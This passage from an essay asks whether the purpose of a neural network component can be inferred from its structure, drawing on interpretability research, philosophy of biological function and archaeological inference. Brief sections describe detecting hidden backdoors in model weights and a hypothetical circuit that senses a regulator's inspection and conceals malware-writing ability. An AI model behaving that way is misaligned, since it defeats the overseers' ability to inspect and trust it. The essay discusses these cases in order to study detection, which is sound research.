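# Inferring what a neural network's internal mechanisms are for from their structure

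## What does it mean to ask what part of a neural network is for?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers examine a network's internal parts and try to work out what each one contributes. They commonly describe the parts by purpose, saying that one "detects" curves in an image or that another "copies" a name from earlier in a sentence. They sometimes base these descriptions only on how a part is built, without having observed it at work. Archaeologists and philosophers of biology have long asked whether structure alone can justify a claim about purpose, but the question is fairly new in computing.

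A small example shows most of the difficulty. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed language models with at most two layers. These models contain attention heads, which move information from one place in a text to another. From the weights of a one-layer model, they calculated that most of its heads raise the score of whatever word they attend to, making a word already in the text more likely to come next. By their summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree. They warned that the statistic is strong evidence but not proof, because a head can pass the test and still lower the scores of some of the words it attends to.

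Saying that such a head "is for copying" combines claims about four things: what the head's weights are, what it does on a given text, what it contributes to the model's output, and why it exists.

### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what the chain computes, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Their values are set by training rather than chosen by a person. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, training starts with random weights, and the model predicts the next word of a text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. The standard method for calculating the adjustments is gradient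 descent. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, change with every input.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. A standard layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Neither replaces the list. Each adds its own result to it:

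$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list for a token after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its MLP. This running total is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can ask what any single head added. A head "attends" to an earlier token when that token contributes a large share of what the head adds. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a more probable next token.

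Researchers look for features and circuits inside this machinery. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations, often a direction, that is associated with a concept and affects the model's behaviour related to that concept. They define a circuit as a set of components and connections that jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. Both definitions include effects, so calling something a feature or a circuit makes a claim about what it does as well as what it is made of.

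### Four statements in one phrase

The four statements are easiest to tell apart for an attention head that does the reverse of copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one such head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the words "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. The head lowers the score of "love", which can leave "war" as the more likely continuation.

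The statement about weights came from calculating what the head does when it attends to only one token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. This calculation uses only the weights, and real text is messier because the residual stream at any position mixes information about many tokens. So the group also measured the head's behaviour on ordinary web text. When the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

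To find out how much of the head's effect on the output came from suppression, the researchers removed everything from the head except the suppression mechanism and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For comparison, they measured the shift when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average. The suppression mechanism alone preserved 76.9% of the effect. For this head, then, the weights were a good guide to both its behaviour and its contribution. The researchers wrote that they did not know why language models form such heads. They found that suppression lowers the model's overall error, which may hint at a reason, but a part can be useful now without having arisen because of that use.

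The agreement is not always so close. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) scored the heads of six language models on 20 operations using only the weights, then ran the models to check the scores. In Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, the scores for copying correlated with the heads' outputs at 0.76 when the heads attended only to the relevant word, and at 0.73 when they could attend to the whole prompt. For producing the last letter of a word, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the whole prompt, which suggests that some heads do different things in different contexts.

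Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads that their method had marked as copying. Accuracy on a copying task dropped from 100% to 68%, while removing random heads left it at 100%. The marked heads clearly contribute to copying, but the model still got about two thirds of the task right without them, so "these heads are for copying" describes the heads better than it explains how the model copies.

A part can even push a model towards the wrong answer. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used published snapshots to follow the Pythia models through training. They tested sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the repeated name and chose correctly between the two only 32% of the time. Dahiya and Blondin selected a set of heads that seemed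 responsible and replaced their outputs with averages, which shifted the model's preference towards Mary.

They did not yet call these "copying heads", because a head might raise John's score for some less specific reason. They applied the label only after changing the name that the heads received from John's first mention, with everything else left the same, and finding that the heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name. The heads passed this demanding test for copying, but their copying made the answer worse. Over the same stretch of training, the model's error on general text kept falling. Copying may well have helped on other kinds of text, and that could be why the heads formed, but testing more sentences about Mary and John would not show this.

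Ordinary wording hides these differences. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, report that 12 to 31% of the weights in such models have a short description of "what the weight is used for". As they explain, they measured only the inputs on which setting a weight to zero changes the model's predictions. This shows when the weight matters, but not what it does on those inputs or why it has the value it has.

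Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that if disabling a component changes the output, the component is causally relevant, but several accounts of its role may predict the same change. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a component's functional role by what activates it, what follows when it is active, or preferably both. Such descriptions are hypotheses until someone tests them, and the survey says researchers have often mistaken them for conclusions.

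To say what a part is *for* is to make a functional claim, which is different from describing what the part is made of or listing its effects. Everything has effects that are not its function. A heart's function is to move blood, for example, but it also makes a thumping sound. Philosophers disagree about whether an effect is a function because of its present contribution or because of past selection.

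### Working from structure alone

Structure alone means the weights and the architecture, the fixed plan of how the parts connect. The token list belongs with the architecture, because without it nobody could tell which row of numbers stands for "Paris". Three kinds of evidence fall outside:

- activations on data, meaning records of what the network computes when someone runs it on actual inputs;
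- interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and watches the result, for instance by ablation (removing or neutralising a component) or activation patching (inserting activations from one run into another);
- training history, which covers the training data, the objective, and snapshots of the network along the way.

Some studies of a network's weights use evidence beyond its structure. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, many of which have a recognisable job. They found the pieces by running the model on text and checking which ones they could ablate without changing its output, so much of their evidence about the weights comes from behaviour and intervention.

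Even when researchers have enough computing power to run a network, the main reason to start from its weights is that they are the same for every input, including inputs that nobody thought to test. A record of activations covers only the texts in the sample. Elhelo and Geva add that covering a head's behaviour thoroughly could mean running the model over its entire training text, which takes a lot of computation and is impossible for outsiders when the developer has not released that text.

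The argument is strongest for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, point out that methods which examine activations can miss a backdoor unless the examiner already has the trigger, and that cryptographic techniques can produce backdoors that no efficient search will set off. They trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of very small transformers, using training examples that had various harmless abnormalities but no backdoors. When given one backdoored network and one clean one, the model rated the backdoored one as more suspicious about 93% of the time for a standard type of attack, and 81% across four types, some of them designed to escape notice.

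Those networks had about 2,000 weights each, a tiny fraction of what a commercial model has. Kabra and colleagues also say that their system detects statistical traces that tend to accompany backdoors, not the backdoor mechanism itself. It can flag a set of weights as abnormal, but it can't identify what the abnormality is for.

A network applies the same weights to every input, but the weights alone don't reveal what happens on each one, because what an attention head adds depends on what reaches it, which depends on the text and all the earlier layers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the problem using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation from the algorithm that achieves it and from the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers know essentially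 everything about a neural network's implementation, since they can inspect every weight exactly and repeat every run. They don't know the algorithm or the goal, and measuring the weights more precisely will not by itself reveal either.

Archaeologists face a similar problem when they dig up a stone blade. They can measure its edge, weight and material as precisely as they like, but they can't observe how it was used. To conclude from the measurements that the blade was for scraping hides, they need a further premise, for example that people used edges of this shape on hides and rarely on anything else, and somebody has to establish that premise independently of the blade. Archaeologists call tested knowledge that supplies such premises middle-range theory, and they have long argued about when it is good enough. A researcher who goes from "these weights raise the score of the attended token"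 to "this head is for copying" also relies on a premise of this kind, usually without stating it.

### Functional claims in AI safety

The difference may matter little for a head that copies words, but it matters more for the claims that safety researchers would most like to make. Barez and colleagues say that studying a model's internals is most needed for finding intents that are not visible in its outputs, for showing that it lacks some capability, and for guarantees that extend beyond the inputs tested. The first of these is a search for purposes in a setting where good behaviour on tests is weak evidence.

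To say that a circuit serves planning, for example, is to say that the model uses information about a later word to choose the words that lead up to it. Finding that activations early in a sentence carry information about its last word is not enough to show this. As Hu and colleagues stress, information can be present in a network without playing any part in producing the behaviour. The early activations might predict the last word only because both depend on the topic.

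The gap is wider with deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes three hypothetical circuits that an interpretability tool might flag. The first detects a regulator's inspection procedures and conceals dangerous capabilities, such as writing malware. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis when a user reports sharp chest pain and difficulty breathing, and directs the user to emergency care. All three conceal information that the model contains, so a description at that level would class them together. But on the standard philosophical account, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false, and whether AI models have intentions is disputed. A developer who deleted all three circuits as "deceptive" would remove the one that hides malware skills from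 inspectors, but the model would then also give out home addresses.

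## What counts as a function, and can a trained network's parts have one?

Nearly everyone agrees that the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make sounds, but philosophers of biology have disagreed for fifty years about why. Their answers matter for neural networks because the same component can have a function on one account and lack it on another.

### Why pumping and not thumping

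On the causal-role account, a part's function is what it contributes to something a larger system can do. In the standard version, from *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975), a part $x$ has the function of doing $\varphi$ in a system $s$ if $x$ can do $\varphi$ there and this capacity belongs in an adequate explanation of some capacity $\psi$ of $s$. For example, the circulatory system can carry oxygen around the body, and the heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the system does this. The heart also thumps, but thumping isn't its function when we explain that capacity, because it plays no part in the explanation.

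On this account, a part's function depends on which capacity we want to explain. The circulatory system can also produce a throbbing noise, and in an explanation of that noise the heart's function is to thump. Cummins accepted this but thought such explanations were of little interest, because they explain a noise by smaller noises. An explanation is worth more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind from it, and when the explanation depends heavily on how the parts fit together.

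Cummins denied that a part's function can explain why the part exists. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes his reason: what the heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence. A heart has to exist before it can pump.

The selected-effects account answers this objection. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, Wright's article changed the direction of the debate, and much of the work of the next twenty years refined its idea. The most important refinement was to look at earlier hearts, because a heart's own pumping did not produce it. Hearts exist today because the pumping of earlier hearts, not their thumping, kept animals alive long enough to reproduce.

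Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this into a theory that a part's function is the effect it was selected for in the past. Millikan distinguished her project from conceptual analysis, which tries to state how people already use a word, so an implication that sounds odd to ordinary speakers is not enough to refute her theory.

The usual version of the theory applies only to things that reproduce, which excludes many parts of the body that seem to have been through something like selection. For example, a developing brain grows more connections between neurons than it keeps, but the connections don't reproduce. Justin Garson's generalised version covers them because it allows a part's function to be an effect that explains why the part persisted when its rivals did not. Garson also requires the rivals to form a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. Without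 this condition, hard pebbles on a beach would have the function of resisting the waves, since they outlast soft ones.

Goal-contribution accounts define functions without reference to history. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini define a function as a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. The heart's function is pumping rather than thumping because only pumping contributes to survival. The contribution must be regular, which excludes lucky accidents. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, protecting people from bombs does not become a function of headaches.

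Dong and Piccinini criticise the causal-role account as too generous. They say it treats both transmitting signals and giving off heat as functions of neurons. This is a little unfair to Cummins, because on his account giving off heat is a function only if it helps explain a capacity being analysed. But the analyst chooses the capacity, and nothing in the neuron makes one choice better than another.

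### Broken parts, by-products and reuse

The accounts differ in harder cases. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors say that it is failing. The selected-effects account easily explains this, because the heart's ancestors pumped even if this heart does not. Cummins's definition is harder to apply, because it requires the part to be capable of performing its function. Dong and Piccinini describe Brandon Conley's repair, which treats a malfunction as a failure to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems.

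On their account, a part malfunctions when it fails to make its contribution at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. They add that digestion slows during hard exercise because the muscles need the blood. This is a sensible trade-off, but someone who examined only the gut could easily mistake it for a malfunction.

In a 1979 paper, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that biologists were too quick to invent an advantage for every trait, when some traits are by-products of how an organism has to develop. They compared these by-products to spandrels, their name for the tapering triangular spaces under the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Resting a dome on rounded arches always creates such spaces, and artists made use of them by filling them with mosaics, though the mosaics fit so beautifully that a visitor might think the architect wanted the spaces for them.

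A spandrel has no selected-effect function when it first appears, even if it is useful. On the other two accounts, it has a function as soon as it contributes to the right thing, such as the church's decoration.

The same disagreement arises when an old part takes on a new job. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, and Gould and Elisabeth Vrba called this kind of reuse exaptation. On the selected-effects account, feathers gained the function of aiding flight only once flight began to explain why animals kept them. Dong and Piccinini give the example of a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar. The mutation helps the bacterium immediately, but selected-effects theorists have to say it has no function yet.

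A good fit can even arise without a local history of selection. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, imagines plants, insects and mice arriving together on a bare island. The plants take root, the insects eat the plants and the mice eat the insects. The resulting ecosystem looks well adapted, but its members acquired their traits elsewhere.

### Functions that people assign

Artifacts get their functions from people. A screwdriver is for driving screws because someone made it for that, and it is also for opening paint tins if a household keeps it for that purpose. A neural network is an artifact too, so its makers' intentions seem like the obvious place to look for its functions.

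Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which a bank has trained to match the credit scores that human assessors gave to millions of past applicants. With different training data, the same starting network could have become a system for guessing political affiliation. They list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose, without choosing among them: what its designers intended, whatever counts as "survival" for the system, and the goals of the system and its human users taken together.

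All three concern the system as a whole. Designers choose an architecture and a training objective, so they can intend attention heads in general to move information between tokens. But they don't intend head 7 in layer 10 to suppress repeated words, and they usually don't know that it will.

Users can assign a function to part of a network. If a company finds that one direction in a model's activations tracks spam, and builds a filter on it, the direction now has the function of detecting spam for that company. But the direction may still be a spandrel, a byproduct of training that the model itself doesn't use for anything.

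### Does gradient descent select?

If neither designers nor users explain why a particular head copies words, the remaining candidate is training. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes each step of gradient descent as moving the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss, the measure of error.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard training as a form of artificial selection. In their view, like traits that raise fitness, arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to last, and an arrangement's function depends on its role in lowering the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes weights in a direction calculated to reduce the loss. They think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing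 it.

Their reply addresses randomness but not a more serious difference between natural selection and gradient descent. Natural selection works on organisms that existed, some of which left more descendants than others. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, so there is no population in which some variants die out. It uses a derivative to calculate how the loss would change if the weights were slightly different, but those slightly different networks never exist.

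Arthur argues that selection doesn't need a population. His "cumulative selection" requires only that a system varies, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state resembles the recent ones in how long it lasts. In his example, guessing a whole 23-letter phrase at random once a second would take about $10^{25}$ years, while keeping each correct letter and guessing again at the rest would take about ten minutes and use only a single string of letters.

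Arthur says gradient descent fits the recipe because weights far from the optimum change quickly and weights near it change slowly. He compares its lack of randomness to selective breeding, in which people also control the variation. However, he includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas, and persistence is a poor guide to function in their case. For example, if an artificial neuron outputs zero on every training example, then in a common design the gradient for all its weights is zero. Training leaves those weights unchanged, so they persist better than any useful weight even though they do nothing.

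There may still be a population *inside* the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random initial weights as the source of variation and says gradient descent amplifies helpful patterns and diminishes others, although in a highly directed way. This is close to Garson's case of connections in the brain, if the parts of a network really compete.

A toy calculation suggests that they can. Suppose two parts add the amounts $a$ and $b$ to an output whose correct value is $y$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-a-b)^2$. The pressure on each part to grow is then the remaining error, $y-a-b$. If $a$ grows first and removes the error, the pressure on $b$ disappears, so the first part's success stops the second from growing but doesn't eliminate it.

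Gradient descent meets Wright's condition fairly well, since many parts of a trained network have their form because of how they affected the loss. It meets Garson's condition only where parts compete, and someone would have to show that the parts in question do. It does not meet the traditional condition, which requires reproduction.

### How specific are these functions?

Philosophers of language models have mostly used selected effects for a different purpose, to explain how a model's internal states could be about anything. On "teleosemantic" theories, a state represents flies if its function is to respond to flies. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) think it is unclear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection. They add that on some leading theories a history of learning is enough.

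Coelho Mollo and Millière are more concerned with what the resulting functions are. The immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token, which it can do well or badly without any reference to the world outside the text. They argue that a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the model the function of producing true statements, so that a false one is a failure. In this stage, people rank the model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is adjusted to score well with the second model.

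People can rank answers only by how true they seem. A persuasive falsehood earns the same reward as a truth, so the training history fits the function "produce statements that raters believe" at least as well as "produce true statements". Cappelen and Dever report an older form of this problem, due to Jerry Fodor. If every small, dark, flying thing in a frog's environment is a fly, then selection does not determine whether the function of the frog's visual system is to detect flies or to detect small, dark, flying things.

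Goldstein and Levinstein's proposal has the same difficulty at the level of weights. Every useful part of a network lowers the loss, so "lowers the loss" does not distinguish a part that copies names from one that closes brackets. To assign a part a more specific function, a researcher has to show which of its effects lowered the loss, and on which texts.

Which account of function we use can change what we conclude about a part. Suppose that Dahiya and Blondin's copying heads, which favoured the wrong name, formed because copying generally lowered the loss on training text. On the selected-effects account, they were performing their function when they produced the error. But for someone explaining how the model picks the right name, their causal role is to hinder that choice.

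### An illustration with weight decay

A short calculation shows how far an argument from training can go. It is an illustration, and it does not describe any real model. Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, a practice called weight decay. For a single weight $w$, with all the others held fixed, training then minimises

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

where $L$ is the loss on the training data and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If training has settled at a minimum, the slope of this total is zero:

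$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\lambda w$$

Now shrink the weight by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, which changes it by $-\varepsilon w$. The loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx (-\lambda w)(-\varepsilon w) = \varepsilon\lambda w^2$$

This is positive for any nonzero weight. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $w = 2$, shrinking the weight by 1% raises the loss by about 0.0004. If a weight has no effect on the loss, nothing balances the penalty on it, so it shrinks to zero. Weight decay would therefore eventually remove the weights of the useless neuron described earlier.

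A nonzero weight in such a network is therefore lowering the training loss, at least locally, which is why it has not shrunk further. Like a selected-effect function, this explains why something has been kept. But $L$ is an average over all the training data. The weight might help with French verbs and slightly harm arithmetic, or it might only cancel an error that another weight introduces. The result also does not extend to removing the weight altogether, which is a much larger change than shrinking it slightly and could even lower the loss.

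The calculation also assumes that training has settled. Arthur notes that gradients of exactly zero are unlikely in practice, and developers commonly stop training a language model while its loss is still falling. A weight may then be nonzero only because training ended before the penalty removed it. The weights alone don't show whether this happened or whether the developer used weight decay at all, so even this modest conclusion depends on knowing something about training.

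### What structure could establish in principle

Cappelen and Dever recall Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, a creature that forms by a fluke and is molecule-for-molecule identical to a person. Swampman's heart pumps, but it has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects account it has no function. A random number generator could likewise happen to produce a file identical to the weights of GPT-2 Small. This twin would contain the same copy-suppression head, which would lower the same scores on the same texts, but no training would explain why it was there. Since the files are identical, nobody could tell from the weights alone which head had a selected-effect function.

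In practice nobody would believe in such a fluke. Arthur's $10^{25}$ years is a good reason to think that an intricate and effective arrangement came from some cumulative process or from a designer. But this inference relies on knowledge of how such arrangements arise, which the file does not contain. It also doesn't establish which effect of the arrangement the process favoured.

On a goal-contribution account, a part's function is what it contributes to a goal. If the goal belongs to users or designers, it lies outside the network. Whether a network can have goals of its own is a separate dispute, which cannot be settled by listing its weights. The weights alone also cannot show that an attention head is malfunctioning, because damage only changes their values. Identifying a malfunction requires comparing the head with what it used to do or was supposed to do.

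Structure is a better guide to the remaining kind of function, causal role. The weights and architecture determine what a network would do on every possible input, so in principle someone could calculate every capacity of every part. But under Cummins's definition, a part's capacity counts as its function only if it helps explain something the whole system can do.

In *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, Mace (2025) discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus, part of a memory circuit in the brain. Researchers activated selected cells there while mice received shocks, and the mice later froze with fear in a different place, where they had never been shocked. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of that place. Mace finds at least six functions that fit the result, and two of them, storing a memory and indexing memories stored elsewhere, are incompatible.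 Deciding between these two requires knowing what the rest of the circuit contributes.

A part may also have a capacity that the system never uses. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that a system may not use information even when it is useful and in a format that other parts could easily read. For example, an attention head might be able to copy any word it attends to, but never attend strongly to a word in ordinary text. A researcher could tell from the weights that the head can copy, but would also need to know what text people give the model to tell whether it ever does.

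## How do archaeologists argue from an object to its use, and what justifies the step?

Measuring a stone blade doesn't show what prehistoric people used it for, and archaeologists can't watch them use it, whereas a researcher studying a neural network can at least run the network. Archaeologists have therefore had to work out in some detail when an object justifies a conclusion about its use.

The American archaeologist Lewis Binford gave the problem its best-known form. The archaeological record is a static set of things in the ground today, while the behaviour that produced it was dynamic and is over. As Gamble (2016) recounts in *Lewis Roberts Binford*, a dispute about Neanderthal stone tools led Binford to take up the problem. The French archaeologist François Bordes had sorted collections of these tools into five types and attributed them to five tribes. In 1966 Lewis and Sally Binford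 attributed the same differences to tasks. They argued that people left some tools at base camps, where they made things and prepared food, and others at places where they went for animals or stone. Both explanations fitted the tools. Binford came to feel that he understood little about what causes such differences, and in 1969 he began fieldwork in Alaska to watch how living hunters left things behind.

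He called the knowledge he was looking for middle-range theory. Building it and using it takes four steps:

1. Document, in the present, how an activity or a natural process causes a physical trace.
2. Define the signature, which is a pattern that this cause leaves and that other causes leave rarely or never.
3. Recognise the signature in ancient remains.
4. Evaluate the inference, by asking what else could have left the pattern and what other remains ought to be there if the inference is right.

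Archaeologists draw linking principles from work in the present, such as "scraping dry hide rounds the edge of a flint". They make a linking argument when they apply such a principle to a particular flint to infer how it was used. The argument can fail even when the principle is true, because other things may round flint edges too.

Archaeologists had long relied on such principles without testing them. Binford (1968), in *Archaeological Perspectives*, objected to the view that a skilled interpreter can read the record by rules fixed in advance. He wanted archaeologists to put forward propositions about the past and test them against the remains.

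### Where linking principles come from

One source of evidence is ethnoarchaeology, the study of how living communities make, use and discard things. Between 1969 and 1972 Binford and his students followed Nunamiut hunters in northern Alaska through all four seasons. They focused on caribou bones, because a caribou's skeleton is the same in every period and only its treatment varies. Some parts of the carcass carry much more food than others, and hunters decide which parts to eat at once, carry home or store. An archaeologist who knows the food value of each part can ask which decisions would have left the bones found at an ancient site.

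The fieldwork also showed that archaeologists can go wrong by assuming that different objects in different places mark different activities. At a lookout near the village of Anaktuvuk, men waiting for caribou played cards, shot at targets, ate, and made masks to sell. Binford recorded where they dropped things, as though he had excavated the site. According to Gamble, the strongest pattern was a set of concentric circles that depended on the size of the objects, not on what they were.

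Archaeologists can use experiments to learn what traces a kind of work leaves, even if nobody does that work any more. In use-wear analysis, an archaeologist makes copies of ancient tools, uses each copy on one material with one kind of motion, and examines its edge under a microscope. Different work leaves different combinations of tiny fractures, scratches, rounding and polish. Scratches parallel to the edge suggest cutting or sawing, and scratches at right angles suggest scraping. Hide tends to leave an edge rounded and dull, while reeds and cereals can leave a bright gloss. The archaeologist then compares the ancient edges with those of the copies. To measure how often such identifications are right, researchers run blind trials, in which the analyst isn't told how someone else used a tool.

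Binford (1967), in *Smudge Pits and Hide Smoking*, gave an example that relies on an old tool instead of an experiment. A scraper from the North American Plains, still in its wooden handle, has distinctive wear on the end that wasn't shaped for scraping. A scraper from an Ice Age site in western Europe has the same wear in the same place but no handle. We can reasonably conclude that the European scraper once had a handle too, because friction against a handle would produce this wear. Binford contrasted this with guessing what an abstract design meant from a similar design in an unrelated culture. The shape of a design doesn't depend on its meaning the way wear depends on friction.

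Archaeologists may find a tool where somebody threw it away rather than where somebody used it, and some of the marks on it may have nothing to do with its use. In the 1970s Michael Schiffer drew attention to what he called formation processes, which include everything that takes objects from use into the ground. People sweep their floors, carry rubbish to a dump, resharpen worn tools and find new uses for old ones. After they leave, frost, running water, burrowing animals and ploughs move what remains, and trampling can chip an edge much as cutting does.

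### Pits full of corncobs

Binford had published his best-known linking argument before he went to Alaska. It concerns 15 small pits scattered around the edge of the Toothsome site in southern Illinois, a farmstead of the Mississippian culture with two houses and a storage building. The pits averaged about 30 by 27 centimetres across and 34 centimetres deep. Each held charred corncobs, without kernels, among charred twigs and bark. Soil free of charred material always lay on top, which Binford took as proof that people had covered the pits on purpose.

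Excavators elsewhere had interpreted such pits as storage pits, ritual deposits or postholes. Binford had initially suggested that the farmers burned cobs to keep mosquitoes away.

Part of Binford's argument depends only on how things burn. The cobs had turned to charcoal, which happens when a fire is short of air, and such fires give off a lot of smoke. Nobody had disturbed the charcoal afterwards, so the pits had not held roasting food or anything else that people would have had to dig out. Binford concluded that these were "smudge pits", made to produce smoke.

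Binford turned to written descriptions of Native American life to work out what the smoke was for. He quoted 13 accounts of people smoking hides, dating from the eighteenth century to the twentieth. Typically a woman dug a small hole, lit a smouldering fire in it and hung a deerskin over the top, often sewn into a bag to trap the smoke. The Natchez and the Creek burned corn ears or cobs, and both peoples lived in the region where archaeologists have found corncob pits. Outside that region, people mostly burned other things, such as rotten wood. Nearly all the pits whose age was known dated from after AD 1000, late enough for the custom to have lasted until Europeans described it. Because the pits matched the accounts in form, geography and date, Binford proposed that the Toothsome farmers had used theirs to smoke hides.

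Binford overstated the match in form when he called it "essentially perfect". Only ten of the 13 accounts mention a hole in the ground, and the diameters they give range from 6 to 18 inches (15 to 46 centimetres). In the Ojibwe account, the smoke came from a pail. The geographical match is uncertain because, as Binford himself pointed out, archaeologists had described such small features so carelessly that he couldn't tell whether the gaps on the map were real.

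Binford did not regard the matter as settled, and he listed ways to test the proposal. In the accounts that mention a season, people smoked hides in spring and summer, so the pits should appear almost exclusively in camps occupied in those seasons. If people also made clothes where they smoked hides, the pits should appear alongside tools such as needles. Women did the smoking, so regional styles of pit should follow regional styles of other things women made, such as pottery. Finally, archaeologists should look for other activities that used the same kind of pit. If they found one, he wrote, the specific proposal could be refuted, and a more general one would have to replace it.

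Patrick Munson soon found one. Skibo, Schiffer and colleagues (2008) report in their own *Smudge Pits and Hide Smoking* that in 1969 he cited several accounts of people using similar pits to blacken pottery with smoke. Munson argued only that Binford's interpretation might be too narrow. Binford replied in 1972 that potters had sometimes used pits for this, but that the most common method needs no pit, so hide smoking was still the better-supported explanation.

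### When two uses leave the same trace

Munson's objection is a case of equifinality, the production of the same observable result by different processes. Its effect on an argument is easiest to see in numbers. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a pit was for hides, $C$ the hypothesis that it was for pottery (ceramics), and $E$ the signature, which here is a small, deep pit with charred cobs at the bottom. By Bayes' theorem,

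$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid C)}$$

The left side is the odds on hides after seeing the signature. The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the signature favours one hypothesis over the other.

Suppose 90% of hide-smoking pits and 60% of pottery pits show the signature. These figures are invented, since nobody has counted. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the two uses were equally likely beforehand, finding the signature makes the odds 3 to 2 in favour of hide-smoking, a probability of 60%. This is a small change, even though the signature is expected of a hide-smoking pit.

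To strengthen the case for hides, an archaeologist would do better to study how potters make smoke than to collect more descriptions of hide smoking. If the signature turned out to occur in every hide-smoking pit, the ratio would rise only from 1.5 to about 1.7. If it turned out to occur in 6% of pottery pits instead of 60%, the ratio would rise to 15. All 13 of Binford's accounts describe people smoking hides, so they help to estimate how often hide smokers dig such pits, but not how often such pits had other uses.

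Binford's reply to Munson concerns the other fraction. If potters rarely used pits, there were fewer pottery pits. Suppose there were four hide pits for every pottery pit. The evidence from the pits then raises the odds of a hide pit from 4:1 to 6:1, a probability of about 86% if these are the only two possibilities. That is fairly strong support, but most of it comes from a belief about how common the two practices were, and only a little from the pits. The belief also has to be about Mississippian farmers, who made pottery, and worldwide practice is only indirect evidence of what they did. The calculation leaves out pits for driving off mosquitoes, which might look just the same.

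### Is analogy good enough?

Every linking argument that relies on living people is an argument from analogy. Lyman and O'Brien call the known case the source and the unknown case the subject. The archaeologist sees that the two share some properties and infers that they share another.

Wylie (1985), in *The Reaction against Analogy*, traces the distrust of arguments from analogy to some very bad ones. In lectures first given in 1906, William Sollas paired Ice Age cultures of Europe with living hunting peoples, including the Inuit and the Bushmen of southern Africa. He took the living peoples to be survivors of the ancient ones, so he could fill any gap in the evidence by describing how the living peoples behaved. By the 1950s some archaeologists doubted that any analogy could be sound. M. A. Smith argued that human activities have no logically necessary link to their visible remains, and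 that trying to argue from one to the other is hopeless. Raymond Thompson thought that accepting an interpretation finally depends on trusting the archaeologist's competence.

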